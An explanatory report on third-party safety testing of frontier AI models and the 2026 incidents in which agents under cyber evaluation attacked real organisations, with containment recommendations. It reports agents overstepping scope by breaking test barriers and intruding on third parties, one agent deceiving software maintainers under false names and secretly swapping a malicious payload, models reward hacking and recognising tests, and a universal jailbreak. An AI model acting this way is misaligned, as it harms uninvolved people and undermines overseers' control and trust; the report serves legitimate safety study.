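# Standards for high-risk AI evaluations by third parties

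## What are high-risk third-party evaluations, and who carries them out?

An evaluation of an AI model measures what the model can do or how it tends to behave. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers of the most capable models, called frontier models, run evaluations themselves before a release and also let outside bodies run some. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) defines a third-party evaluation as an assessment of a model's capabilities, safety properties or security by an organisation distinct from the developer. RUSI, a British defence think tank, published the study with funding from Google.

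Most evaluations, such as scoring a model's answers to exam questions, are harmless. An evaluation is high-risk when the test itself could do damage, either because the model's actions could reach outside the test environment or because the results could help someone who intends harm. In a cyberattack test, the evaluator asks a model to break into a simulated company and steal its data. If the simulation has a gap, the model may attack a real target. In biology, the nonprofit SecureBio asks models to design genetic sequences that evade the screening software of commercial DNA manufacturers. A successful answer is dangerous to publish, even if the model never acts outside the test environment. To test autonomous behaviour, the nonprofit METR gives models tasks of increasing length and estimates a "time horizon", the length of task (measured by how long a human would need) that a model completes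 at a given success rate. Many of these tasks are ordinary software work, but the set-up is hazardous because a model with tools, hours to run and nobody approving each step can take actions the tester never asked for.

An evaluation measures one particular thing, such as a skill or the strength of a safeguard. In red-teaming, experts attack a model or its safeguards to look for failures that nobody listed in advance. An audit checks a developer's practices and claims against a set of requirements, and may not involve running a model. An embedded assessment places outside staff inside the developer, with access to internal systems, so that they can study training and internal use as well as the finished product. Writers use these terms loosely. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) uses "evaluation" for a single test and "assessment" for the wider judgement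 that draws on tests, documents and interviews, but many other writers use the two words interchangeably.

### Capture-the-flag tests and cyber ranges

Cyber testing relies heavily on two formats. One is the capture-the-flag test, in which the evaluator hides a piece of data (the flag) in a target computer system and the model has to find it. According to *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), the format is attractive because a script can score it by checking whether the model produced the flag, and because the tester can set the difficulty anywhere from a simple exercise to a long chain of steps. Anthropic started its own cyber evaluations in February 2025 with a set of 40 such challenges.

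A cyber range is a simulated network of many machines that the model must attack as an intruder would. AISI built one called "The Last Ones", a corporate network that takes 32 steps to compromise, from reconnaissance to full takeover, and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. According to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits*, AISI found in April 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks but did less well on long attacks. About a month later, AISI tested a newer version of the same model, which completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, "Cooling Tower", which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10.

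Realism makes a range both informative and hazardous. Irregular, a company that tests models for several leading developers, argues in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that controlled internet access is sometimes critical because real attackers use the internet too. By contrast, CSIS, a Washington think tank, argues in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* that safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce real systems, and that evaluators should not try to make them do so after the containment failures of 2026.

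### The course of an engagement

Published accounts each cover part of the process, and together they give a fairly consistent sequence.

Before an evaluation begins, the evaluator signs a non-disclosure contract and agrees with the developer on which risks to test, which versions of the model the evaluator will receive, and for how long. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, says that evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days of notice before a public release. For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, SecureBio agreed to five business days, received four, and reduced its assessment to fit. According to AEF-1, a standard for evaluation terms from an industry group called the AI Evaluator Forum, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more.

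Evaluators therefore do as much as they can before they have the model. AISI designs and reviews its tests and drafts the report in advance, including the kind of headline claims it expects to make, so that only the final prompts and settings are left to decide. It also gives each main developer and each pre-release exercise a code name.

The evaluator then gets access, normally through the developer's own interface, to one or more checkpoints (snapshots of the model saved during training). SecureBio (2026) tested two checkpoints of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 between 2 and 9 April 2026. Throughout that period, OpenAI switched off its biological content filters, the separate programs that block hazardous queries. Developers may provide more than the model. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company also provides some of its own test results,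 a promise not to retain the evaluator's data where needed, and, for certain evaluators, the model's written reasoning.

Before a release, Irregular typically runs at least thousands of simulations on the new model and on at least one older or comparable model as a baseline, varying the parameters to cover different threats. The usual turnaround is 48 to 72 hours. One scenario tests whether a model could help a malicious employee of a medium-sized company access sensitive data. The model has to survey the company's systems, find and use private keys, extract records from a production database and try to avoid detection. In a handful of runs, this scenario led models to a real domain outside the simulation. Biology evaluations rely more on people talking with the model. Besides the automated tests on GPT-5.5, three SecureBio scientists spent about 22 hours questioning the model by hand.

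Testing a model for 48 to 72 hours, as Irregular does, may not reveal the best it can do. In 2024, AISI sorted its testing into tiers. The lightest, fully automated tier took a few days to run, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting, and AISI had low confidence that it revealed a model's full capabilities. Thorough testing with expert red-teamers took several weeks. The comparison is rough, because Irregular builds its elaborate scenarios beforehand and its 48 to 72 hours may cover little more than running them. OpenAI cites a cyber range evaluation in which AISI raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) and performance improved by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. A result from a hurried test is therefore best read as a lower bound on what the model can do.

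After the runs, people have to check what the scores mean. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at roughly 13 hours. Its reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, where a model exploits a shortcut in the scoring without doing the task, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Scores can also be too low because of sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging by telling it, in effect, that high scores might block its release. The model still answered correctly, but its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs of recognising an alignment test in 52% of those samples and in none of the comparison samples. This makes the good result harder to trust.

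In the last step, the evaluator reports its findings to the developer, who usually publishes a summary in the system card (the document that accompanies a new model) and decides whether and how to release the model. Some evaluators also publish in their own name. SecureBio shows its reports to the developer first, so that the developer can mark confidential business information, and withholds results that would be hazardous to publish.

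### Why the safeguards come off

A modern model has at least two layers of protection. Filters around the model block dangerous requests, and training teaches it to refuse them. A "helpful-only" model, which SecureBio calls "railfree", has neither and will attempt whatever the tester asks.

The two SecureBio engagements of 2026 show how much this matters. In April, with the filters off but the trained refusals intact, GPT-5.5 refused all or part of 23% of the attempts at evading DNA screening. On a protein-design benchmark, it refused so often that SecureBio could draw few conclusions. For the successor model, OpenAI also supplied a railfree version. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), that version reliably found a known, though impractical, way past one commercial screening algorithm and set a new high score on the task. The version intended for launch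 refused the task outright, so a tester with only that version would have learned nothing about the model's underlying ability.

Refusals and filters can fail, so it is useful to test a model without them, even though the public never gets that version and its score might seem to overstate the danger. AISI's red team found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a single attack pattern that got the model to produce prohibited cyber content for every malicious query OpenAI had provided. A developer also needs to know what its safeguards hold back to judge how strong they must be. AISI therefore asks for a helpful-only version alongside the one due for release, and for the ability to turn safeguards on and off.

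The objection is right that evaluators need to test models with safeguards on as well as off. After the limited release of GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio tested it again, this time with its safeguards on. The model refused 66% of high-risk biological prompts, while the best models refuse over 90%, and it properly answered 99% of the safe prompts. Testing without safeguards also gives the evaluator access, for some days, to something more dangerous than any product the public will see, so the evaluator's own security matters a great deal.

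### Government institutes, nonprofits and companies

Two government institutes do much of the official testing. The UK's AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the federal standards agency NIST, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to ExecutiveGov (2026), which also reported that developers frequently give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards. State bodies can use secret intelligence about threats, and CAISI can test in classified settings, which private evaluators generally cannot. The international network to which both institutes belong, NAAIMES (2026), has also written a step-by-step guide for third-party evaluators, starting with the choice of objectives.

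Independent research organisations, most of them nonprofits, tend to specialise. METR measures how much work a model can do on its own. Apollo Research looks for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals the developer did not intend. SecureBio covers biology. Transluce has agreed to examine OpenAI's own alignment tests for gaps, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

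Commercial firms include Irregular, which focuses on cyber security, and Faculty, a British AI company. The distinction between these firms and the nonprofits is blurred because both receive money from developers. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors whatever the result, though some decline payment. Andrew Freedman, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide.

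### Why developers use outsiders

The most obvious reason to use outside testers is that a company has an interest in whether its own model is found safe. Outside testers can check the company's claims without the same conflict of interest, and can choose which risks to examine. AISI adds that several teams working on a young science will find more than one team would, and that governments need to know what developments to expect. AISI did not offer to certify models as safe, because in 2024 it thought the science was too immature for anyone to do so.

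Developers give a more reserved account. The Frontier Model Forum is their industry body, and Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) recommends outside assessment "where appropriate", as a complement to internal work and never a replacement for it. Audits and regulatory compliance fall outside its scope. It describes three functions:

- Confirmation means checking the developer's own work. An assessor might rerun a test on which a model fell just short of a danger threshold, or ask whether a capture-the-flag exercise measures real offensive skill or just puzzle-solving.
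- Robustness means testing the same safety claim by methods of the assessor's own choosing, as METR and Apollo Research do.
- Supplementation means lending the developer expertise or hands that it lacks, for example a virologist to help design a biology test.

These give assessors very different amounts of independence. An assessor who supplements is close to being a contractor. One who confirms works inside the developer's framework and may miss whatever it leaves out. There can be good reasons to accept less independence. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, it wanted to know how dangerous a malicious user could make the model by training it further. Few outsiders had the computing infrastructure to repeat OpenAI's experiment, so OpenAI had outside assessors review its methods instead. It changed some of the methods in response and published why it rejected the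 other suggestions.

The weak point in the Frontier Model Forum's account is that developers engage assessors at the times and depths they judge most useful. The Forum suggests that targeted confirmation may be enough for a model far from any danger threshold. But outside assessors are there partly to check how far the model is from the threshold, and under this arrangement the developer's own estimate determines how thoroughly they check. The Forum's practical case has some force, because qualified assessors are scarce, thorough work is expensive, and each additional party with access increases the risk of leaks. These are reasons to limit the deepest tests, but they seem to give less support for letting the company under test set the limits.

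### History: voluntary testing since 2023

OpenAI gave outside groups early checkpoints of GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. That November, governments meeting at Bletchley Park in England declared that evaluations should be a key component of AI governance, and the UK institute began building its testing team. The US institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. It took on a national security focus in 2025, renegotiated those two agreements, and in May 2026 signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports. Until recently, outsiders often saw only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late to catch problems that arise during development.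 In September 2026, after a summer of incidents, six large AI companies pledged at the White House to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. By November, OpenAI had signed agreements with four outside organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that one of them would place six people inside the company for four months.

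## What went wrong in the evaluations of 2026?

In several cyber tests in 2026, AI agents (models that act through tools without a person approving each step) attacked organisations and people who had no part in the test. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) argues that the popular label "rogue AI" is of little use to engineers because the agents reached the outside world by different routes.

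In OpenAI's own tests, the agents broke through an existing barrier. In tests that Irregular built, the companies involved believed that a barrier cut the agents off from the internet, but there was none. At the UK's AISI, staff deliberately connected the agents to the internet but never specified what they were allowed to do there. A stronger sandbox (the sealed environment in which a test runs) might have stopped the agents at OpenAI, but it would not have helped at AISI, where the internet connection was part of the design.

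### A barrier broken: OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI ran these tests without an outside evaluator, in an environment that it meant to isolate from the internet. The agents could install software only through a shared internal service. According to Raftari, they began leaving each other notes in that service in May 2026, and by 26 May they had used a flaw in it to get online. Monitoring picked up suspicious scanning on 27 June, but OpenAI did not stop the evaluation. Between 10 and 13 July, the agents combined publicly exposed credentials with flaws in the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of its production workers and copied four private code repositories. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026), a review of 22 incidents and experiments, reports that about 1,200 agents used the improvised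 message channel and about 700 took part in the intrusion. It also quotes an independent investigation's finding that the agents "knew hacking Hugging Face was out of scope". For that investigation, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), two from METR and one from the research group Redwood Research, spent six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI chose the dates that they could examine (METR, 2026). These began on 26 June, a month after agents had first reached the internet.

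### A barrier missing by mistake: the Irregular tests

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar incidents, reviewing 141,006 evaluation runs in which a model might have got online. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that across six of those runs, models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Irregular had built the test environment for all six runs.

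The tests were capture-the-flag exercises. Anthropic told the model in the prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access. But a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the machines connected to the internet, and neither noticed until the July review. The prompts also set no limits on where the model could look for the flag, though Irregular adds that in one scenario the instructions gave the target's name and the internal addresses where the model should find it.

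In the scenario with the malicious employee, Irregular's engineers invented a name for the simulated company and checked whether a real company or website used it, but missed a little-known domain with the same name. In four runs, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated company, found the real company with that name online and broke in. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In a fuller assessment in September, Anthropic added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

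The other two incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July did not depend on a shared name. In the first, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry that most Python software comes from. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials leaked from that system to get into the company's database. In the second, an internal research model could not reach its simulated target, scanned roughly 9,000 others and broke into an unrelated company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

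Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts. While assembling material for METR in August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds, had Claude review the 9.2 million that this scan flagged, and found nothing else as serious. Raftari concludes that an audit is only as credible as its coverage. The first search looked exhaustive, but its size did not show whether Anthropic had left out any transcripts.

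Irregular says such incidents occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually hundreds of turns into a run. But Irregular runs so many simulations, for several developers, that a failure of this kind was likely to happen eventually. The incidents were also hard to spot because they happened late in a run, when the logs were already full of attacks that were part of the test.

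### How far the developers' disclosures share one cause

Three other developers have disclosed incidents in outside tests. Irregular told OpenAI about one on 29 July, and OpenAI (2026) made it public on 4 August. The circumstances closely match those of the Opus 4.7 case. OpenAI's models had also been falsely told that they had no internet access, and a fictional target shared its name with a real domain. A model exploited a basic weakness in the real website, then found credentials and used them to operate the site. Irregular had found no impact beyond the site's own data, though its audit was still going on.

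Meta published a notice in August about a third-party cyber evaluation of its model Muse Spark 1.1. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI, 2026) lists it among the cases in which models attacked real targets. Irregular does not name its customers, but The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* refers to reporting over the summer of "three breaches, three labs, one vendor", and Meta is probably the third lab.

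Google's case became public only in September, through reporters. According to Raftari, Google confirmed that its Gemini model got into the systems of three real organisations in May, during tests by Irregular. The model guessed a password in one case and used publicly exposed credentials in the other two. Google said the model had treated the sites as in scope and that it stopped in all three cases, though only after gaining access. Google reportedly did not disclose the incidents earlier because it judged that the organisations had suffered no damage.

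Irregular said in an August post that all the disclosures since Anthropic's on 30 July stemmed from one underlying issue in a single evaluation scenario. This is right about OpenAI, where the open internet connection and the fictional name shared with a real company both recur. But it oversimplifies Anthropic's July incidents, for which Anthropic describes three different fictional scenarios, only one of them with a name that matched a real company. Anthropic's cases all involved an internet connection unintentionally left open in environments from the same supplier.

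Google's case probably belongs with them. The supplier is the same, the connection was again unintended, and one of the fictional targets again shared its name with a real company. Raftari found no technical report from Google and declines to infer a common technical cause, which seems fair while the only evidence is statements to journalists. Irregular wrote in August that it had waited for all relevant customers to comment publicly, but Google had not yet done so. The post therefore does not reliably show how many developers the problem affected.

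### Access granted on purpose: the AISI tests

From 25 July 2026, UK AISI compared an existing cyber range with a new one, using seven models in 122 runs. The agents had to get through three connected simulated networks to retrieve a flag. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that staff had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work as a human attacker would. The developers' cyber filters were off for the same reason. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions in total against real people, organisations or services outside the test.

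The most serious sequence of actions came from Mythos 5, which searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for words related to the exercise and chose an unrelated project. It then attempted a supply-chain attack, which means inserting malicious code into software that the intended target is expected to use. The agent proposed a code change with a hidden payload, invented people to vouch for it, and wrote under false names to the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept. A member of the public warned that the change contained malware, which the agent denied. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the agent quietly swapped in a new payload while claiming to have fixed an accidental mistake. The maintainer refused the change.

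AISI found no resulting harm, but it concedes that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided, more because people were alert than because of any technical barrier. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, describes a diagram of one such case from AISI's technical report. A suspicious outsider ran the malicious code to see what it did, which briefly gave the agent access to that person's machine. The access was worth little because the machine was a sealed test environment.

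Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions across 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their combined 44 runs. The runs were not independent of each other, so these figures are a poor basis for ranking the models. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. One of GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions began with an access token that another developer's agent had left in public view. In the other, the model exposed a server holding attack code to the internet, though the set-up did not work.

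The activity went on for up to three days before anybody noticed. AISI had no system monitoring the evaluation itself as it ran. On the morning of 28 July, its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour.

AISI's technical report lists five possible contributing factors, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. One is that the scope of authorisation was incomplete. According to OpenAI, the task prompt identified the networks that were in scope and named several systems that were not. It did not say how the agents could use the rest of the internet, so it did not cover a stranger's software project. AISI explains that such instructions had not clearly been necessary for models with alignment training, which is meant to make a model act as its developers intend.

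Some tasks were also misconfigured. In a number of runs, an error in the prompt made the challenge look unsolvable to the agent within the intended scope, although it was solvable. AISI thinks models are more likely to go out of bounds when a task looks impossible. This cannot be the whole explanation, because in some runs the agent went out of bounds even though it had everything it needed to solve the task as intended.

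Järviniemi and colleagues also point to how the software handled long runs. A run that lasts many hours produces more text than a model can take in at once, so the software periodically has the model summarise its work and continue from the summary. In this case the summary called real people "personas" and described parts of the real internet as simulated. Each time the agent resumed work, it started from a description that presented its own mistake as fact.

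UK AISI had reason to expect trouble. On 21 July, four days before the runs began, a post in its *Updates on AISI's work* reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on the same day. UK AISI says it had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. It already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations.

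Willison finds the outcome "entirely unsurprising", given open internet access and disabled filters, and was most struck that AISI had used no network sandboxing. The agents ran in virtual machines that separated them from AISI's other systems, and none tried to break out, but people outside AISI had no equivalent protection.

### Were the models or the set-ups at fault?

Anthropic initially said in July that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It had told its models that they had no internet access and asked them to capture a flag. Cyber ranges often contain realistic details, so a target's realism did not prove that it was real. The Next Web similarly attributes the problem to the supply chain for evaluations rather than to four separate model failures.

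The January incident best supports this view. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization* quotes the finding that the early Opus 4.6 checkpoint tried to abort its task, but the command failed because of another misconfiguration. The checkpoint then "attempted to give up seven more times" before it broke into third parties' systems. In the same review, six incidents involved tasks that the agent could not complete within the permitted scope. For nine others, the published reports do not show whether the agent could have completed the task within that scope.

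By September, Anthropic had changed its mind, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about its models' beliefs based on what they said they believed. It now sees two faults in the models: biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and recklessness in pursuit of the task. To test this, its researchers edited the evidence shown to Mythos 5 and restarted it from points in the original transcript. Stronger signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but barely changed its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

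Anthropic also became less reassured by its July account that the internal research model had stopped by itself. The model kept attacking in most of the researchers' replays of that run, so its decision to stop may have been luck.

Järviniemi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the AISI incident. They took the agent's summary from just before it submitted the malicious code, rewrote it in neutral language, and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then let the model, Mythos 5, continue, with a simulator faking the internet's responses so that nobody could be harmed. When they asked it directly about the maintainer, about four additions were enough for it to answer, more often than not, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 additions, it still continued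 the attack in all 25 runs.

The team then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. The team finds it concerning that any attacks occurred. But the result also supports those who blame the set-up, because the explicit prohibition prevented attacks in 22 runs, whereas extensive evidence had prevented none. AISI had given its agents no such rule about the open internet. Anthropic saw a similar effect with Opus 4.7, which attacked much less often when the transcript contained hints that nobody had authorised the attack.

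The errors in the model's reasoning also leaned one way. Asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 argued in 90% of its answers that the project must be a planted target because it contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Plenty of human programmers keep such a file. In 12% it cited the date, 2026, as a sign of a fake environment. The researchers catalogued 15 kinds of bad argument, and all of them favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. (Reviewers who know that the maintainer was real may be slower to notice a bad argument for the truth, so the imbalance could be somewhat smaller than it looks.)

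Irregular argues that the case of the shared name reveals nothing notable about the capabilities or behaviour of any specific model, because the real site lacked common protections and most frontier models could easily have exploited it. This is convincing for capabilities, since Anthropic and OpenAI both describe basic techniques, and nobody needed a real break-in to learn that frontier models can use them. The argument fails for behaviour, because a site's poor security explains how an agent got in but not why it tried. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that the company was real and continued anyway.

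In a second experiment, Järviniemi and colleagues gave different models the same situations, which is necessary to compare their behaviour properly. They wrote 100 simulated cyber challenges, each starting with a summary of failed attempts, and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the scope. When a model held back, they classified the main reason it gave in its written reasoning.

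| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code out of scope | Main reason given for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
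| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Scores ranged from 0 to 60% on the same scenarios, so the set-up alone probably doesn't determine the results. The reasons for a score matter as much as the score itself, because GPT-5.5 scored 0% mostly by expecting the attack to fail and might do worse where attacking is easier.

The low scores of the newest Anthropic models are harder to interpret because those models suspected far more often than Mythos 5 that their alignment was being tested. The researchers cannot tell whether the models have improved or have become better at detecting tests. The figure for GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, may overstate how badly it would behave towards a real target, because in 89% of its runs the model correctly wrote that the results of its actions were fabricated.

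Anthropic's own replication produced very different numbers for some of the same models. Anthropic built a capture-the-flag task whose only solution lay outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The two experiments count different things, so their figures are not directly comparable. But the same model can go out of bounds in about 1% of one team's scenarios and 30% of another's, so testers cannot rely on a fixed rate of misbehaviour when deciding how much containment a test needs. In both experiments, Mythos 5 was the worst of the models tested.

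The set-ups made the attacks possible, and Anthropic still believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the environments had been offline as intended. The models' dispositions strongly influenced which agents exploited the set-ups and how far they went. This evidence does not settle the separate question of how to divide the blame between the organisations involved.

Much of the evidence also depends on the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect what drives their behaviour. *AI Safety* (2026) infers from this reasoning that in many incidents the agents had a sense of doing something bad and rationalised it. AISI was more cautious in its first report, calling its analysis of what the agent understood "a mixed picture". Almost all of these findings come from the organisations whose models or tests were involved. METR has agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents,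 initially for eight weeks, with access to staff and transcripts. AISI is sharing the transcripts of its own incident with METR for an independent review.

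## How should the testing environment be secured?

The testing environment must contain a new model even if it tries to leave, because testers cannot count on it to stay inside. After an incident of its own, UK AISI wrote that good containment should not depend on a model choosing not to test its boundaries.

The closest thing to a common technical standard is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which NIST, NSA and CISA published on 16 October 2026. It sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate AI agents on long tasks with little supervision. The NSA is the main US signals intelligence agency, and CISA helps to defend civilian networks. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's term for AI. In *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, Johnson (2026)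 calls the document the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing the environments where AI models are tested.

The agencies define an "SI control incident" as an occurrence in which agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's explicit or implicit limits on the task. An agent can cause one without breaking out of its environment. AISI's agents were allowed to use the internet, but their attack on a stranger's software project would still count. A "near-miss" is an event that stopped short of an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. If an engineer finds that a supposedly offline test machine has an internet connection, that is probably a near-miss even if no agent has used the connection.

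Irregular and OpenAI have also listed changes they plan to make. In August, Irregular promised a white paper on running cyber evaluations securely, and OpenAI said it would take part. In general advice on AI agents published in July, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), Australia's national cyber security agency, recommended isolating agents, logging what they do, and using several overlapping layers of protection (ASD, 2026). By October, ASD was treating testing itself as a source of danger. It wrote in its annual threat report that "new threats have emerged from the unintended actions of AI agents and model testing" (quoted in The Straits Times, *Australia warns of 'unprecedented' AI threat*).

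### Before the run

The US agencies ask testers to give agents instructions that state the scope of the task and any restrictions or rules of engagement. AISI's prompt set these limits for the simulated networks but not for the agents' use of the internet. The scope of authorisation therefore has to cover everything the agent can reach, including services it needs for legitimate reasons. A written rule takes little effort to add, and in AISI's later experiment with Mythos 5, an explicit prohibition prevented most attacks. It did not prevent all of them, so testers also need a barrier.

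The evaluator and the developer also need the same understanding of the test set-up. Anthropic and Irregular each misunderstood whether the test machines were online, and Irregular now plans a clearer process for documenting each challenge's set-up, assumptions and parameters with its customers. Documentation alone may not prevent the same mistake, because both companies could sign a statement that a machine is offline without checking. The agencies recommend testing the controls themselves before use. The most basic test of an offline environment is to try to load an outside website from the machine the agent will use. This test takes an engineer minutes and would probably have exposed the fault in Irregular's environments.

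AISI is adding checks that each task is correctly specified and that the intended route leads to a solution. A person or a script can check this by completing the challenge in exactly the configuration the agent will get. The configuration matters because AISI's prompt error affected only some runs. Some experiments need an impossible task. Anthropic built one on purpose to see whether its models would go out of scope. Such tests should run in an environment with no route to real systems.

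Irregular now wants to recheck fictional company names before every run, because people register new domains all the time. Rechecking catches exact matches, and an evaluator could protect itself better by buying the domain before using the name. Neither measure covers near matches. In one of Irregular's cases, a model went to a site whose name was only somewhat similar to the target's and found credentials posted there. No evaluator can check every similar name, but a network that blocks outside addresses makes checking much less important.

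Credentials (passwords, keys and access tokens) need similar care. The agencies apply the principle of least privilege, giving an agent access only to what its task requires. In a cyber range, the passwords an agent is supposed to steal should not work outside the range. The test software may need some real keys, for example to call the model, and these should be stored where the agent cannot read them. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by an executive of the security company Mitiga, proposes giving every agent its own credential, narrow in scope, short-lived and easy to revoke. But an evaluator can remove live credentials only from its own environment, which gives limited protection if the agent can search the whole internet for others. GPT-5.6 Sol used a token that another developer's agent had left in public.

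AISI now says its staff must actively justify internet access. The agencies recommend a strict allowlist where possible, which blocks all addresses except approved ones. Any traffic the test needs should pass through a monitored gateway, where the tester can inspect and stop it. ASD adds that organisations should increase an agent's autonomy only as their confidence in it grows. An evaluator could start a new model on short runs in a closed network and read the logs before granting anything more, though this may be hard to fit into only a few days of access.

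Under the US practices, a test starts only after the organisation's senior leadership is satisfied with a structured risk assessment. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes that one assessment can cover multiple runs. This is sensible for a company that runs thousands of simulations, but the company could repeat AISI's mistake of relying on a judgement made for earlier models. An assessment that covers many runs should probably lapse whenever a more capable model arrives or somebody removes a safeguard.

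### Does a realistic test need the internet?

Irregular argues for internet access on the grounds that a closed test may fail to show what a released model could do if misused. This is a serious argument, because a falsely reassuring result could lead a developer to release a model with safeguards that are too weak. But it does little to excuse Irregular's own incidents, because the company had apparently meant those tests to work without the internet.

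AISI deliberately opened the internet connection for realism. But a human attacker gets several things from the internet, and some are much easier to replace than others.

Software tools and documentation are relatively easy to provide safely. An evaluator can keep a local copy of a public software registry and let the agent install packages from it but not publish to it. This would have kept Mythos 5's malicious package from reaching anyone. An allowlist of approved sites is more flexible but can be less secure than it looks, because many useful sites also accept contributions from users. GitHub is an obvious site to approve because programmers get tools from it, but AISI's agent tried to plant malicious code there. The evaluator therefore also has to restrict what the agent can do on approved sites, for example by allowing downloads and blocking posts.

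The gateway that enforces these rules is also software and may have flaws. OpenAI's agents got online through a flaw in the shared service that installed their software. The US agencies therefore advise testers to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". An allowlist leaves fewer ways out, but the tester still has to attack the remaining ones to find their flaws before the model does.

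Information about the target is harder to replace without losing fidelity. When the target is a fictional company, the evaluator has to write its website anyway, and can add copies of other sites. But copies go out of date, and they contain only what the evaluator thought to include. If a model has a clever idea about where else to look, it may find nothing there, and the evaluator will then underestimate its capabilities.

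The people an attacker might deceive are harder still. Strangers have not agreed to take part, so the realistic options are consenting participants or simulated ones. Simulations can be unconvincing, as when GPT-6 Astra saw through most of AISI's simulated challenges. That is a serious problem for a test of how a model behaves, because a model that suspects a test may behave better than usual. It matters less for a test of skill, since a model can show that it knows how to break into a server even if it knows that the server is a prop. (A model could also hold back deliberately once it notices, so the problem does not vanish entirely.)

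The realism argument for giving agents access to the real internet is weaker than it first appears. Evaluators opened the internet for capability tests, where good substitutes exist for much of what the agent needs. A fake internet does more to compromise tests of behaviour, but those are also the tests in which a misbehaving agent would do the most damage on the real one.

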